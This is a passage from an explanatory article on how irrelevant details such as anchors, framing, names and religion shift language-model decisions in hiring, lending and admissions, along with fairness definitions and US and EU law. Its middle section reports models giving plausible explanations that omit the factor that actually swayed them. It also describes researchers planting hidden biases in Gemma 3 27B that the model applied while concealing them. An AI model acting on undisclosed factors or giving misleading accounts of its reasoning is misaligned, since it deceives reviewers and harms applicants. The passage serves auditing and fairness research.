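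JEV's average sentence was 6.34 months after a total of 2 and 6.81 months after a total of 12, a difference of about two weeks, though the average fell slightly between totals of 2 and 4. The effect was much smaller than in legal experts, whose sentences were 2.5 months longer after a total of 9 than after a total of 3. JEV's were only 0.3 months longer.

JEV's confidence in these sentences never exceeded 18%, which may be why a stray number could shift them. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that even accurate models are susceptible to anchors when their confidence is low. The experiment used only one crime, and JEV's developer warns against reading exact values into its scores.

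Real files contain earlier ratings, requested sums and other people's estimates, and a model's judgment could shift toward these numbers, an effect called anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models that graded other work gave lower scores when the prompt included details of an earlier score. Some models' scores also fell when the prompt only presented the task as a revision, so the number itself may not account for the whole drop. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), more deliberation didn't reduce anchoring, the only bias tested that pushed models in the same direction as people.

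### Scores and cutoffs

JEV's response to framing shows how a test of final answers can miss a large effect. On the classic framing problem, JEV chose the certain option in all 500 runs with the positive wording and in 485 of 500 with the negative wording. Yet the negative wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points. The published confidence figures imply that the probability of the certain option fell from roughly 95% to roughly 60%.

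Both figures are above 50%, so the answer stayed the same, but software often uses the probability itself. A program that acts automatically only at 80% or more would handle the first version alone and send the second to a person. Even smaller shifts can affect a program that ranks applicants, because any change can reverse the order of two people with nearly equal scores. If a program converts the score into a price or an interest rate, every shift can change that price or rate.

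When decisions depend on a cutoff score, the harm from an incidental detail depends on how many cases are close to the cutoff. Suppose a lender has ten applicants in each one-point band just above its cutoff. If a detail lowered every score by three points, 30 more applicants would be rejected, even if the same model, asked for a yes or no instead of a score, gave the same answers as before.

A developer couldn't fix JEV's framing effect by subtracting a constant, because the effect can change direction. In a rewritten version of the problem, the negative wording lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 points instead of raising it, and JEV chose the certain option every time.

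### A form and a fixed rule

Basu and Chakraborty also tried to keep irrelevant details from affecting the decision. The model only filled in a form, and a short program then applied a fixed rubric to it. For a loan, good credit earned two points, stable employment one and low debt one, and the program approved anyone with at least two points. In the stock example, the model recorded the company's finances as strong in both versions, so the program recommended buying in each.

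Flip rates fell for seven of nine models, and the median reduction was 49%. Kimi-K2.5's rate fell from 5.5% to zero and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 5.3% to 0.2%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate stayed at 1.3%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%.

The results also varied by field. Authority flips disappeared in hiring and fell to 10.3% in finance. But in education they rose from 0.9% to 12.2%, and framing flips rose from zero to 16.3%. The cutoff may explain these increases. The education form includes a rating of how well an applicant fits the program, which is still a judgment. If a prestigious source changes one rating from "fair" to "good", the total can pass the cutoff. If the model had decided freely, the rest of the file might have outweighed such a small change.

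As with Laya in the hiring audits, consistency doesn't show that the rubric decides well.

### What an audit of race and gender misses

The JEV study also included a demographic test. The researchers asked the model what opening price to offer a car buyer, using 125 names and sometimes stating the buyer's ethnicity and gender. Either way, the average prices for the six groups differed by at most about $20, on a price of roughly $29,500. An auditor who ran only this test would have passed JEV and missed that the dice, the wording and the order of the answers could all affect its output.

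This instability may also affect groups unequally. Applicants from wealthy families are probably more likely to have a reference from someone well known, so a model that overvalues prestige could favor them even without information about their background.

An auditor can test for these effects with the same paired files by changing a source's credentials, the wording of a probability or an unrelated number, and recording scores as well as decisions. The cases should be new, because JEV got a famous probability puzzle right in all 500 runs but got an adapted version wrong every time.

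## Do a model's stated reasons reveal what moved it?

A paired audit can take thousands of requests. It would be much easier to read the explanation a model writes with its decision and look for anything improper. This *stated reasoning* often comes before the answer as step-by-step working, so it looks like a record of how the model decided.

The record is reliable only if it is *faithful*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors guided the decision. An explanation can be unfaithful even if every statement in it is true, because it may leave out one such factor. Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2023. According to the summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models rationalized answers influenced by biasing features of the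 prompt without acknowledging the bias.

### Two plausible explanations for opposite decisions

In the loan example that opened the first section, Claude Sonnet 4 made opposite decisions when only a sentence about religion differed, and justified them with opposite views of the same debt ratio. Both explanations are coherent because a borderline file contains reasons to say yes and reasons to say no. If no rule fixes how much each reason counts, a model can defend either decision without misstating a fact.

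Neither explanation cited religion. Among all the pairs in which Arcuschin and colleagues found that the sentence flipped the decision, only 12.4% of responses gave religion as a reason.

In another of their pairs, from university admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed a student with top grades, a lawn care business and a score of 1130 on the SAT, a US admissions test. The model rejected the student when he was named Christopher, calling the score "a significant hurdle", but admitted the student when she was named Christina, writing that the score might not fully reflect her potential.

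An incidental detail may affect the decision by changing the model's reasoning. A model writes its explanation one token at a time, and anything in the file can influence each token. Suppose a sentence about religion makes the model slightly more likely to call a debt ratio "concerning", and the rest of the explanation builds on that word and ends in a rejection. The reasoning did lead to the decision, but it doesn't mention the sentence about religion that influenced it. This is conjecture, because the researchers examined only the models' inputs and outputs.

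*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether 16 models needed their written steps to reach their answers, using tasks such as math problems and judging the sentiment of a text. In most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, the steps were necessary less than 18% of the time. In OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, they were necessary 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. The steps are therefore a better guide to o4-mini's answers, but even a necessary step may not reveal why the model wrote it.

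### Searching for unstated influences

Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing among its reasons. It has five steps:

1. **Propose factors.** Software sorts the files into ten groups and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 files, but none of the tested model's responses, and suggests what might sway a biased person.
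2. **Write two versions.** GPT-4.1-mini edits each file so that the factor is present in one version and absent or reversed in the other. GPT-5.2 checks a sample of the pairs for other differences that could matter.
3. **Drop factors that the model openly uses.** The tested model judges unedited files and explains its decisions. If more than 30% of its responses cite a factor as a reason, the search drops that factor.
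4. **Test the flips.** The model judges both versions of about 200 files, then of progressively more. McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction, shows whether the flips favor one version.
5. **Check the reasoning again.** GPT-5-mini reads the responses from pairs that flipped. The search drops the factor if more than 30% of them cite it.

A model counts as citing a fact from the file even if it dismisses the fact as irrelevant, but not if it only repeats it. The check in the second step removed 42% of the proposed factors. For example, the edits meant to vary a school's prestige sometimes replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, which also changed the applicant's qualifications.

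The researchers ran the search on the seven models listed in the first section, all released in 2025, and found 52 unstated effects.

| Task | Files | Unstated effects | Size (percentage points) | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 23 | 2.7–5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 favoring women; QwQ-32B favoring Black candidates |
| Loans | 2,500 | 18 | 1.5–6.0 | Claude Sonnet 4 favoring ethnic minorities |
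| University admissions | 1,500 | 11 | 2.6–6.0 | QwQ-32B favoring women |

The average effect was 3.4 points. Some of the 52 factors reflect the same bias, because the search often tested one bias in several ways, for instance by changing pronouns in one test and first names in another. Some could also be legitimate factors that the model didn't mention.

The 95% confidence intervals of 17 effects include zero, which seems to contradict the significance tests. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two separate samples. That method ignores the pairing of the files, which makes the intervals too wide.

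To test the search, the researchers planted 40 biases in Gemma 3 27B, each time telling it to favor applicants with a certain attribute, never mention that attribute, and justify its decisions only with standard financial factors. The search found 34 of the biases and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the attribute. A model can therefore act on a rule and keep it out of its explanations, at least when told to.

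### What models do mention

The models cited most of the factors that the search rejected. In one hiring test, having a local address instead of a distant one raised acceptance by 20 points, and a stated willingness to learn raised it by 18. The models gave these as reasons in every response checked. None of the unstated factors had effects this large, so reading explanations may be a reasonable way to find the strongest influences on a model but a poor way to find weaker ones.

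How often a model cites a detail that swayed it also depends on the task. In a hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and 79% of the responses cited it. In the loan test, good English raised approvals by 2 to 5 points in three models. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, cited the applicant's English in only 1% of responses where the decision flipped.

A model can mention a factor without explaining how it affected the decision. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast commented on race far more than the other models did. For one racial factor in admissions, it mentioned race in 67.5% of its responses to unedited files, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Sometimes it counted race in the applicant's favor, as adding diversity. In loan files, it sometimes noted the applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The search treats that dismissal as a mention, so it can drop the factor even if the applicant's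 background did affect the decision. Grok had three unstated effects and GPT-4.1 had 12, but this shows that Grok mentions race and gender more often, not necessarily that it is fairer.

A stated reason can also be the wrong one. When QwQ-32B accepted the IT candidate with fluent Spanish, it wrote that her bilingualism would help with Meta's global outreach. If language skills were the real reason, French or German should help too. Arcuschin and colleagues tested this on four other models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and +2 points. The researchers suspect that the models respond partly to the ethnic association of Spanish. But each test used only 200 pairs, and none of the results were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

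Reasoning models may be more likely than other models to acknowledge a hint that was planted in the prompt, but estimates of how often they do so vary. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models acknowledged such a hint, for example a professor's suggested answer, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites another 2025 study that put the figure for reasoning models below 20%.

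With realistic loan files, Arcuschin and colleagues found no advantage from reasoning training. They compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which started from the same base model but didn't get that training. Each had three unstated biases and cited about 97% of the factors that significantly affected its decisions, but only QwQ favored women and only Qwen2.5 favored formal writing. The comparison involves a single pair of models and doesn't settle whether step-by-step reasoning makes biases smaller, which a later section covers.

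### Can readers tell which sentence mattered?

Even if an explanation contains the sentence that made the difference, a reader may not recognize it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 university graduates the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B had written for simple math problems. The participants saw one sentence from the reasoning and four earlier ones, and chose which of the four would change the later sentence if deleted. The researchers had found the answer by deleting each sentence and having the model continue from there.

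The participants were right 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. In a problem about a runner's sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that gave that distance made no difference. The model wrote something else only when the researchers deleted "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

This demanding test may exaggerate the problem because it measures whether the model's next sentence changes, and a model could take its steps in a different order and still reach the same answer. The experiment also didn't include decisions about people. Still, it suggests that the sentences that look like reasons in an explanation may have had little effect on what the model wrote next.

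### Do reviewers follow biased advice?

A reviewer could ignore the explanation and judge the applicants independently. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how well this works in hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They recruited people online in the US and got usable data from 528 of them. For each of four vacancies, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview.

Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified. Two had White-sounding names, and the other two had Black, Asian or Hispanic ones, with memberships in student and heritage groups as a further signal. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In the remaining trials, participants had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other, which revealed a preference.

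For the first vacancy, participants got no advice. For the others, they saw yes-or-no recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers set the moderate bias by measuring how three real embedding models ranked such résumés, and reversed it for some participants. The table shows the statistical model's estimates for well-paid jobs.

| AI advice | Recommendations favoring White candidates | Chance that a participant favored White candidates |
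|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Complete bias toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Complete bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People followed moderately biased advice almost exactly, and resisted only slightly when the bias was complete. The pattern was similar for low-paid jobs.

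Participants' experience of hiring, familiarity with AI in hiring and beliefs about race didn't help to predict their choices. Those who rated the AI's advice as poor still followed it to some extent. Those who called it unimportant mostly ignored completely biased advice when it fit common stereotypes by recommending White candidates for the well-paid jobs and the others for the low-paid ones. But when the bias ran against those stereotypes, their choices shifted by about 49 points, perhaps because they were alert only to the kind of discrimination they expected. These comparisons were exploratory.

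Participants who took an implicit association test about race and status before choosing made less stereotypical choices, by about 13 points in some comparisons. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the test is at best promising.

The participants had little reason to resist the AI's advice, because the candidates were equally good and the rules forced an uneven choice. Using it as a tiebreaker is sensible if nothing suggests that it is biased. The experiment doesn't show that people would interview a clearly weaker candidate because an AI recommended them. But close calls are also where an incidental detail is most likely to change a model's decision.

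### What if the explanation reveals the bias?

Wilson and colleagues' simulated AI gave no reasons. In an earlier experiment, reviewers could see the bias in the explanation. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In the summer of 2023, each made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan.

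Some participants got advice from a conventional machine-learning model that favored men and Germans. The screen showed a grade for every characteristic, so a man might get two plus signs for his sex and a woman two minus signs. The researchers also warned these participants that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. Others got advice from a version that ignored sex and nationality.

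The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. They followed neither very closely, choosing the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time even when the grades were far apart. But the advice still affected whom they chose. They favored women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favored men with the discriminatory one.

The influence was much weaker than in the American experiment, perhaps because these applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave people other reasons to choose between them. Disclosure still didn't eliminate the bias. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

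### One file at a time

In both experiments, people saw several applicants together. Someone who checks a model's decisions often sees one file, one decision and one explanation, and that makes discrimination harder to detect. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (1994), people judged whether salaries were fair in ten departments of an invented company. They easily noticed when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department, but found discrimination harder to detect when no single department showed this pattern.

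Suppose a model approves 500 of 1,000 loan files when they contain one sentence about religion, and 463 of the same files when they contain a different one. This is the 3.7-point gap found for Claude Sonnet 4. At least 37 of the 537 rejections in the second set would have been approvals with the first sentence. But each rejection comes with a believable financial reason, and nothing in the file shows a reviewer which decisions the sentence changed.

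The reviewer could instead compare approval rates between religious groups. By a standard calculation, the reviewer would need about 2,900 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, and a difference in the groups' finances could still explain the gap. If the sentence flips 10% of decisions, testing about 570 files in two versions each would give the same chance of detection, and finances couldn't explain the result.

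## Which details may legitimately count?

A paired test shows whether a detail changed a decision, but people have to judge whether it should have. No single list of forbidden facts would work across hiring, medicine, lending and law.

### Four kinds of detail

| Kind of detail | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and permitted | A patient's age, in a case of chest pain | Heart disease becomes much more common with age |
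| Predictive but barred | An applicant's race, in a loan decision | It can improve estimates of default, but US law forbids lenders to use it |
| Irrelevant | The total of two dice, in a criminal sentence | It has no connection with the crime |
| Contested | A postcode, an employment gap or a prestigious university | It may be informative, but it also tracks group membership or family background |

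Whether a detail may legitimately count depends on the decision. Age is relevant to chest pain, but US law forbids employers to hold it against applicants over 40. If an auditor raises a patient's age from 25 to 70 and a triage model rates the chest pain as more urgent, the change is probably correct.

People disagree most about the last row. An insurer can use a postcode to estimate flood risk, but in a segregated city a lender can also infer a good deal about an applicant's race from it. An employment gap may mean that someone's skills are out of date, or that they were ill or raising a child. A famous university selects its students carefully, but family money and good schools help people get in. In some of these cases, the employer can avoid the argument by measuring what it cares about directly, for instance by giving a skills test instead of guessing from a gap.

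### Should group membership ever change the answer?

One position, *invariance*, is that a protected attribute should never change the answer. Gao and colleagues apply it to hiring and object to both GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names and later models' preference for Black names, because a screener that favors either group fails "the basic requirement of equal treatment". Invariance is easy to test, and an auditor can apply it without settling arguments about history.

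Treating all groups alike is also the usual standard in AI research. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of test questions about fairness and classed 32 of them as rewarding models that do this. One of these counts preferring to date someone of a particular age or gender as bias.

Wang and colleagues argue that a fair model must also recognize when groups warrant different treatment, an ability they call *difference awareness*. The US military draft, for example, applies to men but not women. A synagogue may consider only Jewish candidates for executive director. A clothing store that bans headwear can forbid an employee to wear a baseball cap, but it may have to allow a hijab, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religion.

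The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them alike. They calculated two scores:

- **Difference awareness** is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly.
- **Contextual awareness** shows whether the model makes distinctions only where it should. It is the number of correct distinctions divided by that number plus the distinctions the model wrongly made in the second half.

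A model that makes 700 correct distinctions and 300 unwarranted ones would score 0.7 on both. Guessing would score about 0.33.

They tested ten models between September and December 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

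Four of the eight sets test facts, such as what the law allows, and these make a strong case against applying invariance everywhere. The other four rest on value judgments that many people reject. One, for example, treats extra efforts to recruit underrepresented groups as the correct answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these sets depend on values and advise users to choose the ones that fit their own. The questions also leave out medicine, where differences between groups can matter a lot. The models tested are all old now.

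The two positions conflict less in practice than they may seem to. Few people who want models to know about the draft also want a name to affect a loan. The hard part is specifying the exceptions, and Wang and colleagues doubt that any single prompt could do it. When they encouraged models to notice differences, the models also made more distinctions where they shouldn't have.

### What if the applicant had belonged to another group?

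A paired test changes a word in a file. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced a criterion of the same name, which requires changing everything in the file that would have been different if the person had belonged to another group.

In their notation, *A* is the person's group, *X* is everything else in the file, and *U* stands for background causes that the file doesn't record. Ŷ is the prediction or decision. It is counterfactually fair if, for every possible outcome *y* and every other group *a′*,

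P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side is the probability of an outcome for the person as they are. The right side is its probability for the same person, with the same background causes, in a world where they belonged to group *a′*. Calculating it takes three steps:

1. Use the file to estimate the person's background causes.
2. Change the person's group.
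3. Work out what else in the file would have changed as a result, then make the prediction again.

Swapping a word performs only the second step. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else.

Suppose, for example, that a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 if they belong to that group. A group member with a liking of 5 then has an aggressiveness of 3, and would have had a liking of 3 outside the group.

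An insurer that sets prices only by the liking for red would pass a swap test, because changing the group alone wouldn't change the price. But it isn't counterfactually fair, since it charges this driver for a liking of 5 and would have charged for a 3 if the driver had belonged to the other group. Another insurer subtracts 2 from the liking score of anyone in this driver's group. It is counterfactually fair, because it would charge this driver for a 3 in either group. Yet it would fail a swap test, because changing the group while leaving the liking at 5 would make it charge for a 5 instead of a 3.

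The third step is difficult because it requires a causal model of how group membership affects the rest of the file. Such a model is easy to write for imaginary red cars but very hard for a real applicant's schooling, jobs and savings. The analyst also has to decide which alternative world is relevant, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out. For example, would a woman have chosen the same career if she had been a man? A swap test doesn't require answering such questions, which helps explain why auditors of language models use it.

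Race may affect nearly everything in a file, so the strict definition could leave a lender with very little to use. Some variants allow certain effects of race. An employer might accept an effect that works through an applicant's qualifications but reject one that works through a recruiter's reaction to a name. People have to decide which effects are fair, because that can't be determined mathematically. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that this method keeps only the effects carried along paths that someone has deemed fair.

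Researchers also dispute whether the definition achieves anything that a simpler rule wouldn't. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that it amounts to *demographic parity*, giving every group favorable decisions at the same rate. The intuition is that if the background causes are distributed equally across groups, a decision that depends only on them will have the same success rate in each group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. The two rules at least concern different things. An employer could achieve equal rates by choosing people at random within each group, but an individual couldn't learn from those rates how their own application would have fared had they belonged to another group.

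### Why isn't a good prediction enough?

Using whatever details best predict repayment has several problems. A lender might defend the practice by saying that it only wants to know who will repay, not what would happen in a hypothetical world.

The records may measure the wrong thing. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that uses arrests to predict crime. Arrests are more common where there are more police, so a neighborhood can have a high arrest rate even if its residents break the law no more often than anyone else. A postcode that predicts arrests well would then be a poor predictor of crime.

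Accurate records can also pass on an earlier injustice. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire qualified members of one group. With less income, more of them default on loans. A lender that predicts these defaults correctly will charge them more, so the employers' prejudice lowers their income and then raises their borrowing costs. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition of fairness, the lender would base its decision on causes that group membership doesn't affect. But the lender still loses money if the loan fails, and a borrower who can't repay may be worse off for having received it. The definition gives a reason not to charge the borrower for the effects of prejudice, but it doesn't settle who should cover that cost instead.

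Even without past injustice, a group average may be a poor guide to one member of the group. A careful young driver pays higher premiums because of the accidents of careless ones. Most people accept this for age in car insurance and reject it for race, partly because everyone is young at some point and partly because of how governments and businesses have used race.

Ignoring a predictive factor also causes errors. In the loan audit by Coots and colleagues, for example, women probably overpaid because the platform's model left out sex. Barring a factor is justified only if the benefits outweigh such errors.

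A practical problem is that language models may misjudge how predictive a factor is. In August 2026, Wu and Xiao asked four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which of two simulated patients should go first (*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*). Some fields in the patients' files were proxies, whose values differed between two hidden groups. Because the researchers generated the patients, they knew exactly how much each field revealed about a patient's risk.

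In one test, the researchers showed the language models 80 example patients with known risk scores. The proxies were uninformative, and a simple statistical model fitted to the same examples gave them no weight on average. Yet when the researchers replaced a patient's proxy values with those typical of the other group, the language models' chance of choosing that patient changed by 21 to 29 percentage points. The researchers then made the proxies gradually more informative, until the statistical model's choices shifted by 23 points, but the language models barely adjusted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash shifted by 24 points when the correct shift was zero and by 21 when it was 23, so it was close in the second case only by luck.

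The models also tended to give proxies more weight when their values looked like a scale. Labels from "level 1" to "level 4" had more influence than arbitrary two-letter codes containing the same information, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for DeepSeek. Income bands and neighborhood deprivation scores have this form, so Wu and Xiao suggest auditors check those first.

In a task built from real hospital records, the researchers changed a patient's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, the US program for people on low incomes. Given the importance they had assigned to the insurer, the change should have moved choices by 10.4 points, but it moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 40.3. These were artificial ranking tasks, so the figures don't carry over to a working triage system, but they do undermine the defense that a model uses a proxy only because it is informative.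 Anyone who makes that defense should have to show how informative the proxy is and how much weight the model gives it.

### Can anyone change only a person's race?

Paired tests and counterfactual fairness assume that it makes sense to change someone's race and keep other things the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it doesn't. Her title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy wears white makeup and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification.

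Like most social scientists, Kohler-Hausmann holds that race is a social category rather than a biological one. Slavery, segregation and immigration law gave it its meaning, and it still shapes where people live, which schools they attend and how others interpret their actions. One therefore cannot change a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same.

Her example is a high school diploma. Because of segregation and neglect, the average quality of schools differs between Black and White neighborhoods in most large US cities. An employer may therefore read the same diploma differently on two résumés, and the applicants are identical only on paper. A researcher could name a particular school, but an employer might then make different assumptions about a Black graduate of a mostly White school. To make the applicants equivalent, the researcher would have to know how race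 affects each credential and then judge which differences an employer may fairly consider.

Kohler-Hausmann still thinks audits can provide good evidence of discrimination, though not for the usual reason. In her account, people recognize the results as discrimination because they already believe that applicants with these credentials deserve the same response, whatever their race. "Discrimination", like "cowardice", both describes an act and condemns it, so no experiment can detect it without a moral view about how people should treat the groups involved.

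Philosophers and statisticians have offered several replies:

- **Perception.** Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose that an audit changes the race that the employer perceives, not the applicant's race. This fits résumé experiments well. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether researchers can simply equate the effect of perceived race with discrimination.
- **Components.** Sen and Wasow (2016) treat race as a bundle of elements, such as skin color, dialect and neighborhood, some of which an experiment can change.
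- **Signals.** Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that a name is evidence of race rather than part of it. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could test whether authenticity affects the price by changing the label.
- **Levels of description.** Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, compare race to the color red. If a bird pecks at anything red, an experimenter can't make a crimson object stop being red without also changing its shade. It is still true that the bird pecks because the object is red. In the same way, race can cause worse treatment even though changing it always means changing some of the features that make it up.

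Weinberger's reply is the most useful for testing language models. A model receives only text, so an auditor can change a name and leave every other word alone. There is then a definite answer to whether the name changed the output, regardless of what race is.

Kohler-Hausmann's objection still matters when the auditor interprets the result or decides what else to change. Suppose a résumé belongs to Lakisha Washington, a graduate of Howard University, which is historically Black. Changing only her name to Emily Walsh creates a rather unusual applicant. If the auditor also replaces Howard, people will disagree about which university is equivalent. Mossé and colleagues' method would require the auditor to state which features count as part of race. People may still disagree, but readers can see what the disagreement is about. The auditor could also report both versions of the test.

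### What does US law forbid?

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Both come mainly from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in employment, where separate laws cover age and disability. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main statute for loans, and the Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages.

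The test for disparate treatment can closely resemble a counterfactual pair. In a 2020 Title VII ruling that Mossé and colleagues quote, the Supreme Court tells judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". But the case also shows how hard it is to identify that one thing. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If he had been a woman married to a man, he would have kept his job, which suggests sex discrimination, but if he had been a woman married to a woman, he would have lost it, which suggests that the reason was sexual orientation. The Court chose the first comparison. Weinberger notes that facts about the individual can't settle which comparison is right.

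It is less clear how courts would treat a language model that reacts to a name when nobody intended it to. Coots and colleagues describe disparate treatment in lending as a decision intentionally based on a protected attribute, and intent is hard to establish for a model.

Disparate impact doesn't require intent. As Coots and colleagues described credit law in December 2025, a borrower must first identify a policy that produces a statistically significant disparity. The lender must then show that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose. Courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification and have rejected "market forces", such as the fact that some customers will put up with a higher price. (The next section covers the size of disparity that matters.)

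The two prohibitions can conflict. For the lending platform that Coots and colleagues audited, adding sex to the risk model would have been disparate treatment, but leaving it out risked a claim of disparate impact.

At the federal level, the second risk has shrunk. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, published in August. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the bureau eliminated or narrowed three of that regulation's protections this year, and that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued on October 29. This was the second such suit, according to Law360's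 *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The bureau has also moved away from difference awareness. In June it withdrew a 2020 guide on how lenders could offer special credit programs for underserved communities, as Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports.

### The case against Workday

A federal agency's decision not to enforce a rule doesn't stop job applicants from suing. The most important test so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, against a company whose software helps employers screen applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

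In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company in June 2026. The plaintiffs now want to represent everyone affected, in nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability.

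Workday responded on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes. The company asked the judge to refuse the nationwide classes and break up the age group. It argues that it is only a software vendor, that each employer configures the tools and decides whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

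The filings show how hard it is to prove bias from the outside. The data that Workday handed over doesn't include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyze age. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This similarity is weak evidence in Workday's favor, because most applications end in rejection or silence whether or not the software is biased.

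A paired test could show whether the software reacts to a proxy for age, such as a graduation year. Showing that the software scored a particular applicant, or that the employer paid attention to the score, would require the employer's records. The disputed features, which match résumés to job postings and find past applicants, may not be language models, but a ruling on a vendor's responsibility could affect companies that sell hiring tools of either kind, with or without language models.

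### Rules written for AI

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. They are therefore closer to a test of disparate impact than to a paired test. A tool that penalizes Black names could show no gap if the Black applicants happen to be better qualified. The audits also don't have to cover age or disability, two of the main issues in the Workday case.

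The law has had limited force. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the state comptroller published a critical audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Mills also reports that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defense against discrimination claims. This rule does not settle which details may count, but it stops employers from blaming the software.

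The European Union's AI Act will go further when its rules for high-risk systems take effect. These systems include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring of individuals, emergency triage and assistance to judges. Providers will have to assess and reduce risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses just listed, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Meanwhile, employers and lenders in the EU must still follow its older discrimination and data protection laws, whether a person or a model makes the decision.

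## How large an effect is acceptable?

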